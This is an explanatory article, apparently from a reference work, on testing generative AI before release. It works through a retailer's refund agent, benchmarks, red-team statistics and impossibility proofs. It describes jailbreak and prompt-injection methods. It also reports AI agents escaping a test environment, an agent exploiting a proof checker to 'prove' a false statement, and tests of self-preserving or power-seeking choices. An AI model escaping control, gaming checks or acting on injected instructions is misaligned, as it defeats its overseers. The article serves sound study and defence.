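# Robustness testing of generative AI before release: task benchmarks, adversarial tests and security assessment

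## What robustness means and what is tested before release

A generative AI model is a neural network that produces text, images, computer code or other content from an input, usually a written request, or prompt. Companies sell access to these models and build them into search engines, programming tools and customer-service desks. The companies test the models before release, and outside specialists and governments now do some of the testing too. Robustness testing checks whether a system that did well in the laboratory still does well when its inputs vary, when people attack it, and when it can act on real accounts and records.

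Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including hostile ones. Security researchers often use the word more narrowly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies it to systems that withstand attacks on their security and privacy. This excludes failures that occur without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. The wider sense is better suited to release decisions, because a customer can lose money when a system misreads an email, whether or not an attacker caused the error.

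To illustrate the distinctions, suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to answer customer support email. An agent is a model that can take actions through software tools as well as write replies. This one reads each message, looks up the order and can issue a refund. It handles a million conversations a month.

### Ordinary variation and deliberate attack

Customers who don't mean to trick anyone still misspell product names, ask about two orders in one email, or attach a photograph where the shop wanted an order number. To test how the agent handles this kind of variation, the retailer can run it on a sample of real messages and count the errors. This gives a harm rate, which is the share of inputs from a stated source that lead to an output counted as harmful under a stated scoring rule. Suppose the source is last month's email, the rule counts any refund the shop did not owe, and the agent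 pays one such refund in 10,000 conversations. At a million conversations a month, that comes to about 100 wrong refunds, as long as next month's customers write much as last month's did. The retailer can then estimate what those refunds would cost and decide whether to accept the loss.

Attackers try one wording after another until something works, then use it again. A flaw that ordinary customers hit once in 10,000 conversations can therefore become the only thing an attacker sends. For this reason, testers report a different figure for attacks, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. If a tester sends the agent 200 emails designed to extract a refund and six succeed, the rate is 3%. Multiplying that rate by the month's million conversations doesn't predict the number of successful attacks, because nobody knows how many attacks next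 month will bring, and a real attacker will drop the 194 emails that failed and resend the six that worked.

An attack success rate means little without a threat model, which is a description of who the attackers are, what they want, what access they have and how much they can spend. One threat model for the shop is a dishonest customer with an ordinary account and a free evening, who wants a refund for goods that arrived. Another is a criminal group that wants customers' home addresses, can pay programmers and has access to the same model to practise on. An agent that resists the customer may fail against the group within a day. Vassilev and colleagues similarly classify attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge, and also by the type of system and the stage of its life cycle when the attack occurs.

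### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should block. For example, a customer asks the shop's agent for a convincing fake bank letter and is refused, then gets the letter by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. Many systems restrict their output in response to certain prompts, but less explicit or unfamiliar prompts may still produce harmful answers, according to the generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

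In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits the model's tendency to follow instructions by adding instructions to its input that make it act against its user or operator. In the direct form, the attacker writes to the system. For example, a shopper might pose as the store's head office and tell the agent that all refund limits are lifted for the day. In the indirect form, the instructions are hidden in an email, web page or file that the model reads. A fraudster might send out fake delivery notices that contain, in text too pale to see, an instruction to send the shopper's address to a stranger. A shopper who forwards one to ask where her parcel is unknowingly passes that instruction to the agent. These attacks are possible because the model receives both the operator's instructions and the attacker's text as words to process, and cannot reliably tell which of them carry authority.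 According to NIST, security researchers had by July 2024 used indirect injection to steal proprietary data and to run malicious code on a remote machine.

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has separate categories for attacks on availability (for example, the agent stops answering customers), integrity (it pays the wrong refund) and privacy (it discloses someone's order), and for misuse, where the user puts the system to a forbidden purpose. It lists indirect injection under the first three. A new draft edition of the taxonomy from NIST (2026), open for comment until 18 December, focuses on attacks on agents and gives them a separate index.

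### The model and the application

The retailer in the example pays a developer for access to a model instead of training its own, and builds an application around it. The model is the trained network, and the application is that network together with its instructions, tools, data sources, filters and permissions. The retailer's application has a written refund policy, connections to the mailbox, the order database and the payment system, and a limit on how much the agent may pay out.

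A good test result for the model does not show that an application built on it will also do well. Even if the model reliably refuses to help with weapons or fraud, a general safeguard would not block "refund order 4417", because the request looks harmless. Whether the refund is wrong depends on the order and the refund policy, which only the shop has. Errors can also have more serious consequences at the shop than in the developer's tests, because a false statement by the model can cause a refund to be paid.

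A bad result does not carry over either. Even if injection attacks succeed against a model half the time, they may do little harm when the payment system rejects any refund larger than the purchase price. The retailer may also unintentionally weaken safeguards that the developer tested if it fine-tunes the model, that is, trains it further on its own correspondence. NIST therefore tells organisations to verify after fine-tuning that the controls still hold. The agency also separates risks at the level of the model or system from risks at the level of a specific use, and notes that the remedies may differ. It adds that when components come from several suppliers, it may be hard to trace a fault to any one of them.

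### Three families of test

Task performance tests measure whether the system does its job. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that is run and scored in the same way on different systems. For the agent, this might be 2,000 old emails, each labelled with the correct decision. Where answers are free text, an automated grader, often itself a language model, decides which outputs pass. Two concerns apply to all benchmarks. One is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the model's training data, which means the benchmark tests memory instead of ability. The other is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, a quiz on consumer law may reveal little about how the agent handles a muddled complaint.

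Adversarial tests measure how a system behaves when someone tries to make it fail. Testers can use a fixed list of known attacks or adaptive attacks, which they design or adjust with knowledge of the defence. Red teaming is a looser and more inventive form, in which people or programs act as adversaries and search for failures. NIST describes several ways to staff it: members of the public, who bring their own experience and work best in large groups; experts in medicine, security or another field; a mix of the two; and people working with AI, which can cost less and may find different harms.

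Security assessment covers the whole application, including parts that have nothing to do with language. The assessor checks which systems the agent's account can reach, who holds its passwords, whether logs record each refund, and whether staff can shut the agent off. A flaw in any of these can leave the application insecure even if the model refuses every jailbreak. In its 2024 post *AI Red Teaming*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued that red teaming is one part of test, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). It added that software engineers have used TEVV for more than four decades and that AI evaluators should not reinvent it.

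"Cybersecurity risk" has two meanings in this field, and readers of test reports easily confuse them. The first is an attack on the AI system itself, such as when someone injects instructions into the shop's agent or corrupts its data. The second is an attack that uses a model, such as when a criminal uses it to find a weakness in another company's network or write the code to exploit it. NIST listed both in 2024. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (December 2025) separates them as "secure" and "thwart", and has a third area, "defend", for using AI to protect networks, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

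A high score is good news when the system is the target, because it means the system withstood attacks, but it is a warning when the model is the tool, because it means the model is good at hacking. A low hacking score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard, since a dangerous model can appear harmless when it is given poor tools and little time. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to show the most it can do.

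### Who tests, and when

The developer tests the model first, during training and again before release. It has the fullest access to the model and the strongest interest in releasing it. Next, the deploying firm, here the retailer, should test its application before any customer uses it, and again whenever it rewrites the instructions, adds a tool or moves to a new version of the model. The retailer knows its own customers and policy but usually cannot look inside the model.

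Outside evaluators can work for either party or for the public, but only with the access that companies grant. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses the next problem, which is making the results useful now that leading AI companies have committed to giving outsiders access.

Governments have also begun to test models. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. This avoids contamination if the data stay out of training sets. A second American scheme, under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, concerns the model as a tool. Officials measure advanced cyber abilities against classified benchmarks, then ask developers who participate voluntarily to hand over any model above the threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to "trusted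 partners". In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error.

The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the models it covers among the unknowns. Outsiders therefore cannot say which tests a model has passed by completing the process. The retailer would learn little from the results anyway, because a classified test of hacking ability does not measure how a model handles refunds.

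### What NIST asked for in 2024

NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024 is still a useful record of what careful testing was meant to involve. NIST suggested that organisations set minimum performance thresholds for a "go/no-go" decision on deployment. It also suggested that they draw up threat models, commission independent evaluations in proportion to the risk, and keep red-teamers separate from the model's developers. Red teams were to test for two kinds of cybersecurity risk, prompt injection and the writing of malicious code. Organisations were to give the results, and a record of the risks they could not measure, to whoever had authority to approve the release.

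The agency let each organisation set its own thresholds. For the retailer, the advice amounts to choosing a tolerable number of wrong refunds before seeing the test results. That is sound, but the retailer still has to make the hard decision of what that number should be.

NIST warned that testing before deployment could be inadequate, unsystematic or mismatched to the setting in which people would use the system. Developers at the time reported scores on bar exams and other tests written for humans, but NIST said that such results did not guarantee valid or reliable performance in those fields. Jailbreak tests also might not assess reliability systematically. The gap between benchmarks and real use was likely to grow because small changes in wording altered the models' answers and people used the models in very different settings. NIST recommended field tests with actual users and later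 tried them in a pilot, which *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes.

### Tests assembled to order

NIST's *TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment from August to October, responds to the mismatch by having each organisation build its own assessment in four stages. The resulting "TEVV-Athlon" tests a system with "Events" and "Tools", which yield data on "Blocks" tied to whatever the organisation wants to measure. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026), by Marks, an adviser on technology risk, lists the stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate".

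To use it, the retailer might first state that it aims to pay the refunds customers are owed, pay no others, and keep order details private. Next it decides what would count as evidence for each aim and picks the tests, perhaps a replay of old emails for the first aim, a week of red teaming for the other two, and a trial with a few hundred volunteers to see what the replay missed. It then runs the tests and, in the last stage, works out what the results support. It might conclude that the agent handles simple returns well and that nobody yet knows how it handles forwarded attachments.

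Marks welcomes that the draft sets no standard list of tests that every system must pass. He points to its discussion of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target, and to its preference for several complementary methods over a single benchmark. He worries that compliance departments will turn the framework into another checklist.

Marks does not discuss a drawback of letting firms design their own tests. A firm can make its test easy, and a buyer cannot compare the results of two suppliers who each used their own. Fixed benchmarks allow the comparison. So do conformity assessments, which are formal checks that a product or organisation meets the requirements of a standard or law. ISO and European bodies are writing AI standards for these assessments. But a test that is the same for everyone does not cover this retailer's refund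 policy. If the agent's supplier sends the retailer impressive scores, Marks would have the retailer ask, among other things, what the supplier did not test, which would very likely include the retailer's own mailbox.

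## What a passed test can prove

Suppose the retailer tests the agent on its own mailbox. It draws 520 emails at random from the past year, runs the agent on each one and finds no wrong refund. The agent will handle a million conversations next month. For ordinary customers, elementary probability gives a useful answer to how many wrong refunds the retailer should be ready for. For attackers, some researchers have used logic rather than statistics to ask whether any set of safeguards could stop them all.

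### No failures in 520 emails

If the agent's true harm rate is p, a randomly drawn conversation goes well with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, meaning that a failure in one does not change the chance of a failure in another, all n conversations in a test go well with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would pay about 1,000 wrong refunds next month, yet it passes a test of 520 emails with probability 0.999^520, or 59%. An agent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 passes 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 100 passes 0.5% of the time.

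The same formula also gives an upper bound on the harm rate, p. The bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, the usual threshold for calling a result surprising. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For a large test this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. With 520 emails the bound is 0.57%, or one conversation in 174, so the retailer cannot rule out about 5,700 wrong refunds a month.

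That does not make 5,700 likely, and the true number could be zero. The 5% means that, over many tests, this method would set the bound below the true rate at most one time in 20. A single wrong refund among the 520 would have raised the bound only to about 0.9%, so a clean result differs less from a nearly clean one than it may seem.

The retailer can also start from the loss it will accept. If it accepts 100 wrong refunds a month, a rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs a test of 29,956 emails with no failures allowed, which an agent at that rate would pass less than 5% of the time. A test this strict also rejects good agents. An agent with half the accepted failure rate would pass only 22% of the time. A larger test that permits a few failures would reject fewer good agents, but someone has to label the extra emails.

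### How far a clean result should change a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety testing. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a system, a higher and a lower harm rate, and asks how much a clean result should shift belief towards the lower one. Kaur measures this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. Multiplying the prior odds on the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

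Suppose the supplier promises that a new version of the agent has halved its error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The old rate would produce a clean run of 520 emails 59% of the time, and the new rate 77% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of old to new is 0.77. After a clean run, a retailer who thought the promise equally likely to be true or false should lower the chance that it is false from 50% to about 44%. The same run would be stronger evidence if the harm were more common. If the disputed rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, it would lower that chance to 7%.

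Kaur rearranges the formula to find how many trials a given change of belief requires. Each column heading in the table is the higher rate, and the alternative is half that rate. The first row needs no alternative because it depends only on how often a system at the stated rate would pass.

| What a clean result achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
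| A system at this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds on the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Which row to use depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If the shop would lose ten times as much by releasing a bad agent as by delaying a good one, and the odds that the agent is good start even, the evidence should raise those odds tenfold before release. A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than a delay needs the bottom row.

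Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in the odds that one test result can produce on a given budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes more data than putting a bound on one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each system. A retailer who chose between two suppliers by testing each on 520 emails would be relying mostly on chance.

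### One failure against a clean sheet

In a test of 520 prompts, one failure is stronger evidence than no failures when the higher rate is below about 1 in 750. At 1 in 1,000, one failure multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 1.54, while no failures multiplies them by 0.77. At 1 in 100,000, one failure provides about 266 times as much evidence as no failures. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so for a test of 100,000 prompts it is near 1 in 144,000.

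Kaur presents the other side of the crossing as good news for benchmarks, because a test with no failures there "outweighs" one with a single failure. But the two results support opposite conclusions only in the narrow band of rates between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375, where the test with no failures is the stronger evidence. At a rate of 1 in 100, a tester expects about five failures in 520 prompts, so, as Kaur notes, even seeing one is evidence for the lower rate, and seeing none is stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

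All of this concerns how often something happens. One reproducible example is enough to show that a model can produce a dangerous output, but no number of trials without one can rule it out.

### Choosing a red team

A fixed list of prompts is bad at finding rare failures, so the retailer might hire a red team. Firms that sell this service often quote their attack success rate. Kaur shows why that rate is the wrong basis for choosing a firm.

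Suppose a hypothetical team breaks into 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails against the shop's agent, the odds that the agent is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, because the team fails against 10% of unsafe agents and 90% of safe ones. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If a second team also breaks into 90% of unsafe agents but into 85% of safe ones, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. Even five independent failures by the second team lower the odds less than one failure by the first, although both teams can advertise the same 90% success rate against unsafe agents. The rates for both teams are Kaur's illustrations.

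To estimate the rates, a tester needs a control, such as a copy of the agent with a known flaw planted in it, and a second copy believed to be sound. Kaur finds that laboratories often build models that could serve as the flawed control but almost never report how often their procedure catches them. If the model under test behaves better when it detects an evaluation, the procedure will also catch the control more reliably than it catches a real flaw in that model.

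The retailer should also count independent attempts as trials, rather than individual messages. A red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one in response to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person, or at least a new attempt with nothing carried over from the first. Counting each message as a trial would treat one piece of evidence as a hundred independent ones.

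### Repeated prompts and the wrong inputs

The same problem affects written benchmarks. Authors often reword a few dozen templates, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With a correlation of 0.1, the retailer's 520 emails count as about 274 independent emails if they come in families of ten, and about 153 if they come in families of 25. If all ten versions of an email always succeed or fail together, the retailer has run only 52 independent trials, and its upper bound rises from 0.57% to 5.6%. The correction is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model of the clusters for a formal bound.

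Adding more prompts to a test does not reveal failures on kinds of input the test leaves out. Suppose the retailer tests only typed messages, and next month one customer in a hundred forwards a delivery notice. The agent could mishandle every notice and still pass a test of a million typed messages. A clean result bounds the harm rate only for the population of inputs the tester sampled from, unless someone can show how other inputs relate to that population.

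Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another. Their similarity to the real queries was about 0.06. The collections are a poor match for ordinary traffic, but they imitate attackers and might resemble real attacks quite well. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic that could be used to check this.

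Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, a security firm's laboratory, so readers may want to discount the paper's views on what the field should do next. That affiliation is no reason to doubt the formulas, which are elementary and can be checked with a calculator. The central one dates from 1983. The inputs are more questionable, because Kaur assumes the harm rates instead of measuring them, assumes that trials are roughly independent, and treats 100,000 trials as the practical limit for a tester. Kaur also leaves open whether an attacker who adapts could find rare failures with fewer trials than the formulas require.

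### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

Kaur's limits apply to a test that records only pass or fail. A more sensitive measurement can provide more information from the same prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues found one in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same prompt differently each time. An email that causes a wrong refund once in 300 runs will usually look harmless in a test that runs it once. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Even when no prompt produces that behaviour during the test, some have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the highest ones show how the maximum rises as the number of prompts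 increases.

The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. For a test of 1,000 prompts it works as follows:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores. For each, note S(ψ), the share of all prompts that score at least as high.
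3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b. For many distributions the extreme tail is close to straight on this scale. The pattern is known to statisticians as a Gumbel tail.
4. Extend the line to the point where S(ψ) is one in a million, and convert that score back into a probability. The result is a forecast for the most dangerous prompt among a million.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 requests and compared its predictions with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's word probabilities, which takes much less computation than generating thousands of replies.

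The forecast for the most dangerous request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. The probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

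Other forecasts did better. The predicted share of requests that would routinely trigger the behaviour was off by a factor of six or seven, compared with at least 2,000 for the simpler method. The predicted chance that at least one of many requests would succeed was off by a factor of about 20 when the forecast started from 1,000 requests. That chance matters to the retailer because small risks add up. If each of a million conversations has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

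In a more realistic trial, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and forecast whether the most dangerous request would succeed more than half the time. They were right in 75% of cases. They also forecast how likely the worst system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, was to make a model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in a multiple-choice question. The average error of these forecasts was 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test has yet led the model to the bad choice, and in those cases the average error rose to 0.14.

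A shop that tests 1,000 emails and then handles a million conversations needs a forecast for a thousand times as many inputs, the largest jump that Jones and colleagues studied. They also drew the test and "deployment" data from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies. The method therefore shares Kaur's weakness about wrong inputs, and I would not expect a forecast based on last year's customers to hold for a fraudster who has spent a week practising.

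### Vassilev's argument from Gödel's theorem

No sample of tests can settle whether a determined attacker will eventually get through. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST and the lead author of its catalogue of attacks, tries to settle the question by proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). He adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent, finite set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the length of computer programs.

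The argument starts with a policy that forbids certain prompts and a "checker", which stands for the guardrails. The checker accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. The steps are these:

1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts. Anyone can add harmless words to a forbidden prompt and get a longer one that is still forbidden, so there is no longest one.
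2. Choose a large number n. For each forbidden prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. Apart from a fixed part, this program contains only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. For large n the whole program is far shorter than n bits.
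4. Suppose the search succeeds. A program shorter than n bits has then output x, although the checker has just accepted a proof that no such program exists. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds.
5. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, and the checker cannot confirm it for any of them.

Vassilev concludes from a theorem that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it and jailbreak the system. A second version of the theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length.

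The conclusion does not follow from the steps. The checker cannot prove a fact about the length of the programs that output x, but a filter can block x without that fact. The search in step 3 runs through prompts that, by Vassilev's own definition, the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the proof never produces a prompt that gets past the guardrails. An agent that refuses every message is a simple counterexample to the broad claim, since it stops every adversarial prompt, though it also never pays a refund. The version for real models has another gap, because the statement about program length is false in one of its two cases, and a checker is right not to accept a false statement.

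Vassilev also gives an informal argument, which is more persuasive. Attackers can hide a request in verse, in a role-play or in a sentence with several readings, and people can invent such disguises faster than anyone can write rules against them. Experiments can test this claim.

### What a sound impossibility theorem covers

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a result that avoids the counterexample, because they require a perfect guard to pass every permitted output as well as block every forbidden one. If a model can produce any finite string of text, such a guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can correctly classify every possible output as forbidden or permitted. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever delete a customer's files is not, because no algorithm can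 determine for every program whether it would do so. For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

Infinitely many errors can still be rare. Amer and colleagues show this by taking a finite set of outputs that covers nearly everything the model produces in normal use. A guard that passes the permitted members of this set and blocks all other text lets nothing forbidden through, and it seldom blocks a permitted answer to a customer. However, no single algorithm can build such guards for every case. The theorem also does not rule out a perfect guard for a model with a maximum output length, which real systems have, although finding one might be impractical.

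Existence theorems of this kind don't establish how often attacks succeed or what they cost, which is what the retailer most needs to know. Amer and colleagues calculate the minimum expected loss per conversation by multiplying the share of conversations that come from attackers, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the smallest loss from a success. If one conversation in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, 3% of attempts work and each success costs at least $80, the shop should expect to lose at least $2,400 over a million conversations. If the fraudsters share the messages that work and nearly every attempt succeeds, this minimum approaches $80,000, even though the theorem is the same. Amer and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to replace "the system must never output X" with a tolerated error rate, under a stated pattern of use and against a stated adversary.

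*The Defense Trilemma* (2026), another impossibility result, concerns a narrower class of defences, namely filters that are wrapped around a model and meet certain mathematical conditions, including leaving useful requests intact. It explicitly warns against reading the result as proof that defence is futile. Its theorems do not cover safety training, changes to a system's architecture or human review.

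### Proving one system safe

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain why tests favour the attacker. One example is enough to prove that a system has an exploit, but passed tests prove that it has none only if they cover every possible input. Kang and Kim also prove that any automated attacker with a rule for when to give up will wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs, however well its developers trained it. Their example is an OpenAI test environment from which AI agents escaped in July 2026. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents chained together flaws that no test had covered.

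It is still possible to prove that a particular system has a particular property. The usual method is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no single step can break. For the shop, the invariant might be that total refunds on an order never exceed the price the customer paid. The total starts at zero, and the payment system rejects any refund that would take it over the price. So no sequence of emails can break the rule, and the retailer can know this without testing a sample of them.

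The proof guarantees safety only if its assumptions are true. Kang and Kim list four: the program that checks the proof works correctly, the mathematical theory behind it is consistent, the formal rule captures what people mean by safety, and the system in the proof matches the one in use. Recent updates to Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed flaws that AI testing had found, including one that an OpenAI agent exploited to "prove" a false statement. A formal rule can also miss part of what people mean by safety. A refund cap, for example, still lets the agent pay small refunds that the shop does not owe, and nobody has a formal rule for telling whether a complaint is honest.

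### NIST's case for continuous updates

Vassilev published the argument in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. The following month, NIST drew on it to tell organisations to abandon the "one and done" model of security, in which they secure a system once and then rely on it. NIST proposed three continuing tasks: red teams should try to find new adversarial prompts before attackers do, developers should update the guardrails against each discovery, and operators should prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev described the aim as making new exploits cost more than attackers can spend.

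This advice is sensible with or without the proof. If the theorem did show that every finite set of guardrails fails, it would also apply to the set after each update. The case for updating depends on whether updates make attacks slower and more expensive, which only measurements of real attempts can show. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt and defenders no explicit guidance on which rules to add.

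Continuous updating also makes test results go out of date sooner. The retailer's bound of 0.57% applies only to the version of the agent that handled those 520 emails. If the supplier changes the guardrails, the retailer can't assume the bound holds for the updated agent unless it runs the test again or has good reason to think that the change didn't affect ordinary refunds.

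## Fixed benchmarks across many tasks

When the supplier changes the model behind the shop's agent, the retailer has to test again, and a fixed benchmark makes the new result comparable with the old one. Suppose the old version got 60 of 2,000 stored emails wrong and the new one gets 50 wrong, correcting 15 old mistakes and making five new ones. If the two versions had handled different emails, luck could easily explain such a small gap. Because they handled the same emails, the retailer can compare the results one by one. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least as uneven as 15 to five only about 4% of the time. The retailer can also examine the five new mistakes to see what the update made worse.

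Rerunning the test takes little work because the emails are already labelled, and the same test can be used on a rival supplier's model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from January 2026, describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but states that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

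### How to assemble a suite

A suite is a collection of benchmarks that test different abilities. Its designers choose the abilities, the test items, the wording of the prompts, the grader, the number of runs and the method for combining the results. Each choice can change which system ranks first.

The most detailed recent advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. The group completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks to begin by writing down why they are testing and what ability they want to measure. If the ability has several parts, it recommends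 measuring them separately. For the shop, that would distinguish an agent that misreads photographs from one that misunderstands the refund policy.

Next, the network advises evaluators to survey the public benchmarks, read some questions by hand, and check that the questions are varied and suitably difficult. A test that every candidate passes, or every candidate fails, can't help the retailer choose between suppliers.

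Whether to give every model the same prompt depends on the purpose of the test. A shop that will use the same written instructions whichever model it buys should test every model with those instructions. A government that wants to know the most a model can do should adjust the prompt to suit each model. In both cases, the graders must apply the same rules to every model.

A tester who adjusts the prompt risks finding wording that happens to suit these particular questions. The network's remedy is to split the items into three sets. Evaluators explore with a handful, tune the prompt on roughly 70–80% of the items, and leave the remaining 20–30% untouched until the final run. With 2,000 stored emails, the retailer might read five closely, tune its instructions on about 1,500 and report the score on the other 495 or so. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and someone with a very large collection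 could tune on a smaller share.

A simple program can check whether an agent refunded the right amount. If evaluators use a language model to grade whether replies were clear and polite, they should compare its grades with human grades on a representative sample. Automation can also bias the choice of what to measure towards abilities that a machine can score easily.

Finally, the evaluator decides how many times to run each item and how to combine the results. Suppose an agent handles a certain email correctly 70% of the time. Over five runs, its average score will be about 70%. If the evaluator uses the majority result, the agent passes with probability 84%. If one success in five is enough, a rule called pass@5, the probability is 99.8%. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can try five drafts and keep the one that works, but it makes no sense for refunds, because the customer gets only the first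 answer.

### HELM and later suites

The historical template for broad coverage is Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), which Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2022. Before HELM, developers mostly picked their own tests. The Stanford team found that the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, and that some prominent models had no task in common. The team tested 30 models under the same conditions and raised that coverage to 96%.

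HELM had 16 core tasks, including answering questions, summarising news and detecting toxic comments. For each task, the team tried to measure seven things: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its success rate), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. To measure robustness, they made small changes to the inputs, such as typing errors, and scored each item by its worst result. One large model answered 72.6% of a set of questions about stories correctly, the third-best score, but only 38.9% by this measure.

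Broad coverage is expensive, and later suites have often been narrower. Stanford's *HELM Capabilities* (2025) uses five benchmarks, one each for general knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, dialogue and mathematics. In 2026, NIST's statisticians used three to compare 22 leading models: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages). Evaluators can also assemble their own suite with Inspect or Moonshot, two software packages that include many public benchmarks. AILuminate, an industry suite, tests for harmful replies.

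Newer suites also test agents on whole jobs. In τ-bench, for example, an agent handles customer-service requests under a company's rules, which is close to what the retailer needs. The network's guidance mostly leaves agents to other documents, because testing agents raises extra questions about the tools and the test environment.

### What an average hides

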